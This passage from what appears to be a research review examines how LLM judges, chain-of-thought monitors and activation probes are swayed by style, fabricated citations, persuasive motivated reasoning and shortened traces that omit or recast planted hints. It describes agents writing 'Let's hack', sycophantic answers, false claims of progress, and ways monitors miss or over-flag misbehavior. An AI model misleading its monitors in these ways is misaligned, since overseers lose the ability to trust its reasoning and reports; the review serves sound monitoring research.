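| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Confidence | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Confidence | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Formatting | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Formatting | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges did on the same pairs before the rewriting, so the size of the style effect is unknown, but the error rates in the table set an upper limit. Opus got 1.0% of confidence pairs and 2.4% of formatting pairs wrong, so style can account for at most that many errors, and some may have had other causes. For Gemma, the limits are 7.2% and 8.8%. These are small effects for such heavy-handed rewriting, although style is unlikely to sway a judge that can easily tell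 which answer is right. Comparing two proofs with subtle flaws would be a harder test.

Warning the judge helped against confident wording, where gpt-oss and Gemma each got 18 more pairs right out of 500. With the warning, all three judges did slightly worse against formatting, but the losses of two to four pairs could easily be chance. Self-critique helped in both tests, most of all for Gemma on formatting, where it got 22 more pairs right. But when a separate model trained to detect other biases wrote the critique, all three judges became less accurate on formatting.

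These gains are hard to interpret because the confident or well-formatted answer is wrong in every test pair. A judge that responded to the warning by always choosing the plainer answer would score 100%, even though it had replaced one bias with its opposite. Adding pairs in which the polished answer is right would reveal this, since that judge would get all of them wrong.

The confidence test also changes more than style. Like "probably" in the earlier example, "It is possible that" weakens the claim, so a judge may be right to prefer the firmer answer.

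Fabricated evidence had a much larger effect than tone. Another test drew questions from the same source as the confidence test, but its wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions. Opus picked the right answer in only 78.8% of pairs and Gemma in 51.0%. These errors are failures on substance, since a false citation is a false claim, but a judge might make them because citations usually accompany good answers. A warning raised Opus's accuracy to 90.6%, while self-critique raised it only to 84.4%. Opus's critiques often identified the citation as fake but still concluded that the original verdict was unbiased.

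### Whether stronger judges are less swayed

In each of these studies, the more capable judges tended to be less influenced by style. Opus 4.6 beat two smaller models on both of Yin and colleagues' style tests, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no preference for LaTeX, while two weaker judges did. But the pattern is not dependable. When judging empty responses, Qwen2.5 72B did far worse than the 7B model from the same family, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for more than half of the MATH and AIME problems, while GPT-4o did so for 29% and 4%, respectively.

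Newer judges have done very well on ordinary responses. Since August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues have used a language model to compare final answers with references, the task on which Zhao and colleagues' judges failed. On earlier editions of their benchmark, the model agreed with the known labels for 99.65% of responses. That accuracy is reassuring for everyday grading, but it does not rule out that empty openers could mislead the judge, since models rarely produce them unless training has rewarded them.

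The most recent graders with published results are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Dekoninck and colleagues used them to regrade responses to BrokenArXiv, a benchmark in which models are asked to prove statements known to be false. The judge decides whether a response claims a proof, changes the statement without saying so, admits that it is incomplete or points out that the statement is false. Each gave the same grade as the original judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, for at least 96.9% of responses. Muse Spark Open's score changed most, rising by 5.0 to 7.5 points because some of its answers were ambiguous or incomplete.

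Such agreement cannot settle the question, since judges with the same stylistic preferences would also agree. The task is also easier than grading a proof, because any claimed proof of a false statement must be wrong, so the judge doesn't need to find the error. The judge also has to consider tone, because a response that hedges about its proof deserves a different grade from one that doesn't. To test whether style affects how these models grade real proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues could have each model score both the solvers' original Olympiad proofs and Gemini's rewrites.

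## Monitors that read reasoning for signs of misbehavior

While a judge compares an answer or a proof with a standard of correctness, a CoT monitor has to work out why a model acted as it did, often from a few sentences of the trace. Sometimes the wording makes this easy. OpenAI found that a monitor caught far more cheating when it could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, partly because agents wrote things like "Let's hack".

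A monitor that responds to such phrases can flag a model that mentions a shortcut only to reject it, and can miss a model that takes the shortcut but offers a respectable reason. Some developers write a style cue into the monitor's instructions. The prompt for the authority-hint monitor in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* lists reasoning that is "unusually brief or weak for the difficulty of the question" as a sign that a hint influenced the answer.

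### Hints that a model mentions and rejects

In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted hints that pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and ethics. They used eight kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer A, a metadata tag containing an answer, a snippet of code that checks for one, and a system message announcing unauthorized access to the answer. Six open reasoning models answered the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then read each trace and response and judged whether they showed any misbehavior.

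In one example, the metadata gave the answer as C. The model wrote that its own analysis pointed to B, considered that the metadata might be wrong, and kept B. The monitor still flagged "a reliance on the metadata answer without adequate justification". In another, the expected answer in the code snippet was C, and the model correctly answered D. The monitor flagged this trace partly because D conflicted with the "implicit answer key", so here it faulted the model for not following the hint.

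A third example is more directly about style. In a chemistry problem, the model wrote "This is getting complicated", "Wait" and "I think I'll go with option B", and the monitor flagged uncertainty and circular thinking. The reasoning may well be weak, but that isn't misconduct. A monitor that treats doubt as a sign of misbehavior would also flag thinking models more often, because they express more doubt.

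Yang and colleagues estimate the rate of wrong flags by multiplying the share of traces that the monitor flagged by the share of answers that stayed the same despite the hint. For the model Qwen3-14B, this gives 54.7%. They estimate the rate of missed cases by multiplying the share of traces not flagged by the share of answers that switched to the hinted one, which gives 2.3%. Multiplying these overall rates assumes that the monitor flags traces that followed the hint as often as traces that did not, which would mean it cannot tell the two apart. Neither figure is therefore a count of actual mistakes.

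The study reports two more products of this kind, and the four together give the underlying rates, which are more informative. The monitor flagged about 86% of Qwen3-14B's traces. The model switched to the hinted answer about 20% of the time and kept its original answer about 65% of the time, so its answer changed in about 35% of traces. Even if the monitor flagged all of those, the other 51% of traces it flagged must have had unchanged answers. It therefore over-flagged, marking at least 78% of the traces in which the model kept its original answer.

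Yang and colleagues also observe that more accurate models get more wrong flags, and they take this as a sign that the monitor responds to local wording. Their formula would produce the same pattern even if the monitor did not respond to local wording, because more accurate models keep their answers more often. The share of traces flagged fell with model size, from about 95% for the smallest model to about 83% for the largest.

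It is less clear what triggered these flags. Yang and colleagues suggest that the monitor looks for mentions of the hint. But by the same calculation, only about 13% of Qwen3-14B's traces admitted to using a hint, and the study does not count the traces that mention a hint and dismiss it. The monitor's instructions may have contributed as much. They list reliance on metadata, references to answer keys, and guesses followed by rationalization, then prompt the monitor to name any other misbehavior it can support. With those instructions, a monitor can find something to flag in most long traces. Some of the flags may be fair, since a model that keeps its answer may have guessed it originally.

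Results also depend on the choice of monitor. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o mini flagged innocent traces most often, while GPT-5 nano rarely did so but missed more misbehavior. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a monitor correctly cleared 97–99.8% of traces written without a nudge, even though its instructions said there had been one. These traces are easier to judge because the model had no nudge to mention. The harder cases are those in which the model saw the nudge but did not change its behavior. One part of that study had only 15 of these, and the monitor flagged all 15. In *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, a monitor was almost always right about both kinds of innocent trace, so over-flagging is not inevitable.

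A restyling test could separate the possible triggers. A researcher could take a flagged trace that mentions a hint and rejects it, then remove the mention in one version and only the "wait" and "maybe" in another. The monitor responds to the mention if the flags disappear in the first version, and to the tone if they disappear in the second.

### A monitor that must quote its evidence

To reduce wrong flags, Yang and colleagues wrote a more demanding prompt, called MoME. The monitor must check for eight kinds of misbehavior, quote the exact passages that support each finding, and rate its severity. They also trained a small monitor, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 7,352 pairs of reports. The reports in each pair gave different verdicts on the same trace, and training favored the report with the correct verdict.

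They score each monitor from 0 to 100 with a harmonic mean:

100 × 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is 1 minus the product for missed cases, and b is 1 minus the product for wrong flags. They report that the trained monitor scored highest on six of the eight kinds of hint.

A monitor can score well on this measure without flagging anything. If 20% of answers switch to the hinted one, such a monitor has a = 0.8 and b = 1, so it scores 89. The next table compares the trained monitor with two imaginary ones that ignore the trace, using the rates implied by the study's results for Qwen3-4B.

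| Hint | Never flags | Flags everything | Trained monitor, on four question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that checks the answer | 96 | 43 | 93.7 to 97.1 |
| Unauthorized access | 61 | 84 | 52.7 to 78.8 |

The code snippet changed few answers, so a monitor that flags nothing scores well, and the trained monitor did about as well. The unauthorized-access message changed more than half of the answers, so a monitor that flags everything scores well. The trained monitor scored lower than that on all four question sets. GPT-4o mini, with the MoME prompt and no extra training, scored 84.2 on all four, the same as a monitor that flags everything would.

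The trained monitor scored an average of 83.4 across all 32 combinations of hint and question set. The same model with the same prompt but no extra training scored 84.6, and a monitor that flagged nothing would have scored about 84. These results give no reason to think that quoting evidence, or training on such reports, makes a monitor more accurate.

Quotations let a person check the monitor's work, but they would not have prevented the mistake in the metadata example. A monitor can accurately quote "the metadata says C" and still misreport what the model did with it. To avoid the mistake, the monitor would also have to quote the passage where the model rejected it.

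### Justifications that persuade a small monitor

Missed cases are the more dangerous failure, and a persuasive reasoning trace can cause them. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to adopt a different behavior in each of five settings: complying with harmful requests, or preferring risky options, safe options, immediate rewards, or delayed rewards. They then gave each trained model a written "constitution" that asked for the opposite behavior and had it reason through those principles before answering.

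Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less. Their traces also contained more motivated reasoning, which in psychology means arguing toward a conclusion one already wants. Howe and Carroll distinguish this from unfaithfulness, since a trace can accurately record slanted reasoning.

In one example, the principles told the model to recommend whatever offered the greatest long-term benefit. The choice was between a fine sword now and a legendary one in a year. The model recommended taking the fine sword now, arguing that the better one might disappoint and that "I may not even need it in a year".

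The monitor, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, read the principles, the trace and the answer, and decided whether the model had complied. As a control, Howe and Carroll had it judge the same cases without the trace. They then counted the cases in which it correctly reported a violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after reading the trace. This excludes cases in which the monitor just misunderstood the task. The count rose over training in all five settings. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, the count stayed between 0 and 2 out of about 60 test cases, with no upward trend. The sword example is one of the rare traces that led Gemini to approve a violation.

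The control shows that the trace changed the verdict, but the rising count is weaker evidence that traces became more persuasive. The count includes only violations, and violations became more common. If traces change the monitor's verdict on a constant one in five violations, the count rises from 2 to 10 as violations rise from 10 to 50. Dividing the count by the number of violations the monitor caught from the answer alone would remove this effect.

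Howe and Carroll also count only the cases in which the reasoning did harm. In others, the trace may have revealed a violation that the monitor missed without it. A small model's verdicts can change for no good reason when its input gets longer. Giving the monitor an irrelevant trace of the same length would show how often that happens.

The monitor's instructions also matter. In one version of the study, the monitor is told to judge only whether the model made a reasonable, good-faith effort to apply the principles, not whether its final choice was correct. The instructions include a sample verdict that approves a trace presenting an immediate reward as a source of long-term value. A monitor that accepts such an argument is partly following its instructions. Without the trace, it has no argument to credit and can judge only the choice.

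Gemini's near-perfect result could come from flagging too much. The same model flagged about 86% of Qwen3-14B's traces in Yang and colleagues' study, and a monitor that flags everything will catch every violation, however persuasive the reasoning. The prompts differed, so Gemini may have been much more selective here. The rate at which it wrongly flagged compliant answers would show whether it was.

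Howe and Carroll checked Gemini in a separate role, rating how motivated each trace's reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of them rated 50 traces on the same scale. The two ratings matched exactly for 27 traces and were within one point for 46. They often disagreed with the small Llama model's verdicts on this task, so it seems to have trouble recognizing a slanted argument even when asked to look for one.

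These problems are mainly about substance rather than style. The sword trace contains a misreading of a principle that was available to the monitor, and it supports that misreading with speculation about the future. The argument would be just as bad if it were written more bluntly or more hesitantly. In this report's terms, the small monitor has low error sensitivity.

Presentation may still have helped, because the trace goes through the principles by name, which looks like compliance to a reader who doesn't follow the argument. To measure that effect, a researcher could keep the argument and remove the named principles, or keep the named principles and replace the argument with nonsense.

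### Shorter traces and what they leave out

Length is a style feature that developers change on purpose, because long traces are expensive. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to write less. They used three methods: a hard cutoff, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then read only the traces and judged whether a planted influence had affected each answer.

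They measured monitorability with a score called g-mean², which other researchers had introduced. It has to deal with the fact that a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Let p₁ be the share of hinted answers when the hint is present and p₀ the share when it is absent. At least this fraction of the hinted answers must be due to the hint:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Let f be the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. Let c₀ be the share of traces it clears when there is no hint, and c₁ the share it clears when the hint is present but the model answers differently. Then:

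g-mean² = min(1, f / R) × √(c₀ × c₁)

For example, a hint that raises the share of answers matching it from 20% to 50% gives R = 0.6. If the monitor flags 45% of those matching answers, the first factor is 0.75. If it clears 98% of the traces without a hint and 90% of those in which the model resisted one, the second factor is about 0.94, and the score is about 0.70. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, so this score avoids the flaw in Yang and colleagues' measure.

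Because the first factor is capped at 1, the traces could become less revealing without lowering the score. With R at 0.6, the factor equals 1 whether the monitor flags 60% or 90% of the hinted answers.

One test concerned sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user's views. The model learned those views from a short profile or inferred them from material such as emails. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its untrained version, although some traces were about 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces usually began with the user's profile and tied the answer to it. One contained the line "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects", and a single sentence like this is enough for a monitor to detect sycophancy.

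The other test used medical questions with an added remark that most colleagues, or most doctors, favor a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models lost more than 0.2 at the tightest target, 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Part of that fall may reflect a change in the model's behavior rather than in its traces. The remark about colleagues raised the share of hinted answers by 21 points before training and 31 points after it, which would usually raise R and therefore the share of answers that the monitor has to flag.

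Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the drop in score depended more on how far training had shortened a model's traces from their normal length than on how short the traces were. Olmo3-7B trained with the tightest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with the hard cutoff, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

Some of the heavily shortened traces hid the remark by leaving it out. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor classified 6% of responses as ignoring the remark before training and 40% after, even though all of these responses gave the hinted answer. Other traces kept the remark but presented it as confirmation of a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". For Qwen3-4B, the share of such traces rose from 11% to 37%.

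Both changes affect the substance of the reasoning, because omitting an influence removes evidence and recasting it gives a misleading account of why the model chose its answer. The contrast with sycophancy may come from the tasks. A model advising Greg has an obvious reason to discuss him, whereas a model answering a medical question has many clinical facts it can cite instead of colleagues' opinions.

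Yang and colleagues tried eight ways of shortening or lengthening Qwen3-4B's reasoning and found that the model acknowledged hints more often when its outputs were longer (r = 0.63). With only eight methods, it is unclear whether length or some other difference between the methods explains the correlation. The medical results fit this pattern, but the sycophancy results show that the acknowledgment can remain after a large cut in length.

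These models would pose a different problem for a monitor told to treat unusually brief reasoning as a warning sign. Efficiency training also shortens innocent traces, so the monitor could start to flag them. DeepSeek's results do not rule this out for other prompts.

### Tone compared with false claims

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only the style of agents' reasoning raised judges' rate of wrong acceptances by 5 to 10 percentage points, while false claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points on GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) found that a monitor's overall accuracy hides how heavily the monitor depends on the written reasoning in some cases.

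False content did at least twice as much damage as tone in the direct comparison, but tone still matters. If a developer used such a judge to review 1,000 failed tasks, wording alone would lead it to accept another 50 to 100.

The other missed cases were also mostly due to content. Howe and Carroll's small monitor accepted bad arguments, and the shortened medical traces omitted or relabeled the influence that the monitor was looking for. Making monitors ignore style would do little for these cases, because the arguments and omissions would be the same. Training monitors to check whether a justification follows from the principles would do more.

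Wrong flags are harder to attribute to either style or substance. When a monitor flags a trace that mentions a hint and then rejects it, the monitor is responding to a claim rather than to style, but it fails to account for the rejection. Hedging and backtracking seem to have caused the flag on the chemistry trace, but one example doesn't show how common this is. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano behaved very differently, which suggests that a monitor's general tendency to flag traces matters more than either of these causes.

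False statements also differ in how easily a monitor can check them. A screenshot can disprove an agent's claim that it selected the right date, but no record of a model's actions will contradict its claim that colleagues merely confirmed its diagnosis. Lewis-Lim et al. could tell that such remarks from colleagues changed the answers only because they had also asked the questions without the remarks.

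## Probes that predict correctness from internal states

PRMs, judges and monitors take text as input, so rewording a trace directly changes their input. A correctness probe takes the model's internal activations, which may hold information that never appears in the trace. Published probes often predict correctness well, but much of their apparent accuracy can come from how hard the problem is. In two studies, text-only classifiers did about as well as the probes, or nearly as well.

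### What the probes can predict

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of six open reasoning models and four datasets, three of math problems and one of logic puzzles. Each probe predicts whether the answer at the end of a chunk of reasoning is correct. Many of the best probes were linear. They added up the activations with fixed weights and turned the sum into a probability, so whatever information they used was easy to extract.

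On test problems from the same dataset, most probes had an AUROC above 0.7. The probe for a 32B model on AIME exceeded 0.9, while the one for an 8B Llama model on the logic puzzles reached only 0.67. The probes' predicted probabilities were also fairly well calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by grouping answers with similar predicted probabilities and comparing each group's average prediction with the share of its answers that were correct. If a probe gives a group of answers 0.8 on average and 70% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues report that every ECE was below 0.1, but their table has values up to 0.14.

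The probes performed worse on unfamiliar material. For an 8B Llama model, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH, 0.83 on GSM8K, 0.76 on AIME and 0.63 on the logic puzzles. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on AIME was 0.28, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop the model could not assume that answers with a predicted 90% chance of being correct were right about 90% of the time.

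Zhang and colleagues also applied probes partway through a chunk, before the answer appeared. The probes' accuracy on MATH was 79% at the end of a chunk and only 14 points lower a tenth of the way in. They conclude that the activations carry information about whether the coming answer will be right. But the probes may instead be detecting how easy the problem is, which would predict correctness if the model usually gets easy problems right. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their probes with a predictor that sees only the question.

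### Pairs within and between problems

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Yigit Utku Bulut shows how AUROC can conceal this. Some of the right–wrong pairs behind an AUROC consist of two attempts at the same problem, and the rest combine attempts at different problems. If λ is the share of pairs from the same problem, the overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

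A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at that problem. All pairs of attempts within a problem tie, so AUROC(within) is exactly 0.5, though AUROC(between) can still be close to 1.

Suppose a model attempts an easy problem ten times and gets nine right, then attempts a hard one ten times and gets one right. A score gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy problem and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one. The ten right and ten wrong attempts form 100 pairs:

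| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but within each problem it is 0.5, so the score is no better than chance at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

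The score is also perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 90% of the attempts scored 0.9 are right, as are 10% of those scored 0.1. Good calibration therefore does not show that a probe tracks the reasoning either.

Many studies collect only one attempt per problem, so λ is zero and the AUROC doesn't measure whether the probe can distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. Collecting several attempts helps only a little if the AUROC is still pooled across problems. At λ = 0.01, roughly the share in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, a probe that improved from chance to perfect discrimination within problems would raise the pooled AUROC by just 0.005.

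### How far difficulty goes

To test how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 attempts at 91,573 problems by how often the other attempts at the same problem were right. This measure of difficulty is crude, because 92% of the problems had only one other attempt, but its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes. The same method reached 0.917 on a set of graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each.

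These figures show that difficulty could account for the published results, but not that it does. A second test comes closer to showing that it does. An earlier study by Joey David reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe applied after only four tokens of reasoning, with one attempt per problem. Bulut recreated that experiment using a public dataset in which a 7B reasoning model attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. To obtain the activations, Bulut fed the recorded text back through the model. The pooled figures below use eight attempts per problem, and the within-problem figures use all 256 attempts at the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers.

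| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The probe at the fourth token reproduces the published result but does no better than guessing within problems. The decline in the pooled column also supports Bulut's explanation. After four tokens, the activations still carry much information about the prompt, and that information fades as the model writes more. If the probe had detected how the attempt was going, it should have improved as the attempt went on.

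The outcomes of some attempts could be predicted early. Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and three of these probes had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 at the fourth token. On two of those three problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without much reasoning. But the three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. A probe trained across problems, with each problem's average activations subtracted, never had an AUROC above 0.556 when distinguishing between attempts at the same problem.

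This evidence comes from one compressed 7B model working on mathematics, and it covers only the first 512 tokens. At the fourth token, the 95% interval for the within-problem figure runs from 0.466 to 0.527, which rules out a strong average signal at that point. Bulut's experiment on two other small models is much less informative because it had only 33 test attempts. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens to a baseline that used only the question raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the change runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so a useful gain remains possible.

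These results don't refute Zhang and colleagues either. Their probe takes its input where an answer has just appeared, and its accuracy rose toward the end of each chunk although the problem stayed the same, which suggests that it picks up more than difficulty there. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem comparison would shrink Zhang and colleagues' figures considerably. Their traces contain both right and wrong intermediate answers, so they could make the within-problem comparison without generating new traces. They would also have to match answers by position, because a model that corrects itself produces its right answer later, and a probe that responded only to position could then seem to recognize correctness.

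### What remains between attempts at the same problem

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did find a signal that difficulty cannot explain. Kirin studied a 2.6B-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Given some facts and rules, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of each answer, and Kirin excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens.

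On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. The gap nearly disappeared on a second set of 1,164 questions, where Kirin added simple facts about each question to the baseline, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683.

Kirin next compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline, so it did detect something about the attempt. But that information was also in the text, because a classifier that used only word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens got 75% of the pairs right.

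Timing seems to explain most of this result. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came first in 185. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other 52. Kirin suggests the model was reaching a wrong answer too quickly, which resembles the short failures in Bulut's data.

Haste is a risky cue for a detector. On this task, quick conclusions were associated with skipped reasoning, but a model can also reach a sound conclusion quickly, especially after the kind of training for brevity that Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied. Kirin's probe might then score good attempts too low. The signal may also be specific to the task and the model, since the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a closely related model, and neither figure is clearly different from chance.

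Choosing the best of several attempts at one problem also tests whether a probe detects more than difficulty, since the problem is equally difficult for every attempt. *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with fewer than 10 million parameters to score each reasoning step from the model's attention weights and token probabilities. Although trained only on mathematics, the network matched or beat process reward models up to 810 times its size across mathematics, planning and general knowledge. The tests included choosing among attempts at the same problem, so the network was probably using more than difficulty.

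DeepSeek-R1 labeled the network's training data and also graded the steps in the test. If it graded a certain writing style more highly, the network could have learned that bias and scored higher on the test because of it. DeepSeek-R1's labels matched human labels on 87% to 99% of steps, depending on the dataset, which limits how much this bias could have affected the results.

### Locating the step that went wrong

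A detector that follows the reasoning should be able to find where an attempt failed, not only that it did. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cut each wrong trace off at many points and had the model continue several times from each, which gives an estimated chance of success V at every point. The best chance still ahead at step t is:

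V*(t) = the largest V at step t or any later step

The failing step is the first at which V* is 0.1 or less. If the chances after steps 1 to 6 are 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0, the failing step is the fifth. The third step does not count, because the chance rises again to 0.4 after the fourth.

The median failing step came 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. A pick counts as correct if it lands within two steps of the failing one. On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, a probe trained specifically to find the failing step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the 8B model they tried only one probe, of a different design, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

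None of the individual probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested was better than counting steps, but the activations may still contain the location. Averaging the scores of five probes did beat counting steps under one of two training settings. The labels are noisy, since they come from as few as 4 continuations at every second step. For about half of the traces, the activations recorded for the final step came from a position in an earlier step, and the researchers did not rerun the tests with corrected positions.

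Their probe for overall correctness had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. These features include how often the model checks its work or backtracks, and the number and length of its sentences. Most of them are matters of style and, like the hedging words discussed earlier, can predict correctness without any check of the mathematics. The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that it used information in the activations. The scores for both the probe and the classifier also compare attempts at different problems, so difficulty probably contributes to each.

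At a cutoff of 0.5, the 8B probe wrongly accepted 81% of traces in which a single step had ruined an attempt that could have succeeded, compared with 47% of traces from which the model could still have recovered at every point tested. A probe that responded to an attempt's overall style might fail like this, since one bad step changes the style very little. But the activations do not make this result inevitable, because a second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order.

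### Removing format from the activations

A probe can also use the format of a question. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tried to measure this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (2026) by subtracting the influence of format from the activations. Their probes predicted the type of reasoning a question calls for, not correctness, but the same method could also apply to probes that predict correctness.

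Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, chosen to represent deductive, inductive (generalizing from examples) and abductive (finding the best explanation) reasoning. A linear probe identified the type of reasoning from the model's activations with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used regression to predict each activation from three format features: the question's benchmark, the number of answer options and the response's length. After they subtracted the predicted part, a new probe was 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the original accuracy came entirely from format.

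The experiment cannot support that conclusion because all the deductive questions came from one benchmark, all the inductive questions from another and all the abductive questions from a third. The benchmark and the reasoning label therefore match exactly, so removing information about one also removes information about the other.

For example, suppose one activation takes the values 2, 3 and 4 on deductive questions and 7, 8 and 9 on inductive ones, so that a cutoff at 5 separates them perfectly. Regressing the activation on the benchmark predicts the average for each group, 3 and 8. Subtracting those averages leaves −1, 0 and 1 in both groups, and no cutoff can separate them. The result would be the same whether the original gap came from the format of the questions or from a real difference in reasoning. Similarly, subtracting the effect of correctness from the activations would make any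 linear correctness probe look worthless.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal along with the format. They suggest subtracting only the number of options and the response length, but leave that to later work. Another of their results suggests that the number of options is not the main cue, since a probe was still nearly perfect on the two benchmarks with four options each. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options was right 33.3% of the time, which looks like a mistake. Only the abductive questions have two options, so such a classifier should get all 250 of those right and half of the other 500, or two thirds overall.

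Another limitation is that the activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe could have used the question, or some preparation for answering it, but not the style of a reasoning trace.

Their warning still holds, because 100% accuracy is no evidence that a model reasons in different ways when the label and the source coincide. The fall to chance isn't evidence against different ways of reasoning, either. Subhnil and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that format can account for a probe's accuracy, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

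A better test would include each type of reasoning in each format. Researchers could train a probe on deductive questions in format A and inductive questions in format B, then test it with the formats swapped:

| | Deductive | Inductive |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Format A | Format B |
| Test | Format B | Format A |

A probe that depends on the type of reasoning would remain accurate, while one that depends on format would get almost everything wrong, so the probe's accuracy would distinguish the two explanations. Sahoo and colleagues recommend two related designs, benchmarks with a uniform format and probes for different types of reasoning within a single benchmark.

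The equivalent for correctness probes is a restyling test. Researchers would feed the restyled trace through the same model and apply the original probe without retraining it, since retraining would test whether some probe can work in the new style. They would also need a control for unfamiliar text, because a model's activations may change simply when it processes prose it would not have written. One option is to reword a trace and then have the original model reword it again in its usual style. If the probe's score changes as much for this version as for the restyled one, the change comes from the rewriting process and not the style.

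### Sarcasm, recital and the intent to deceive

Researchers have come closer to testing the effect of tone on dishonesty probes, which use a model's activations to predict whether it is being deceptive. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on a 70B Llama model in 2025. One was trained on examples that contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other on role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

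All the test cases were harmless. In some, the model said false things openly, as sarcasm or in a game of "Wrong Answers Only". In others, it played a character, or recited, paraphrased or translated a lie that someone else had supplied.

| Test | Honest responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong-answers game, counterfactual prompts, recital | 87–100% by both probes |
| Visiting alien, paraphrase, translation | Under 36% by both probes |
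| Medieval peasant | 96% by the role-playing probe, 4% by the instruction probe |

These probes do not isolate the intent to deceive, because an actor who rehearses the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" deceives nobody. It is less clear what they do detect. Sarcastic remarks and many of the answers in the game are literally false, so a probe for false statements would flag them too. The sample answers fit this explanation in part. The alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, while the peasant believes that people can see evil spirits. But falsehood alone doesn't explain the instruction probe's behavior, because it flagged almost none of the peasant's answers.

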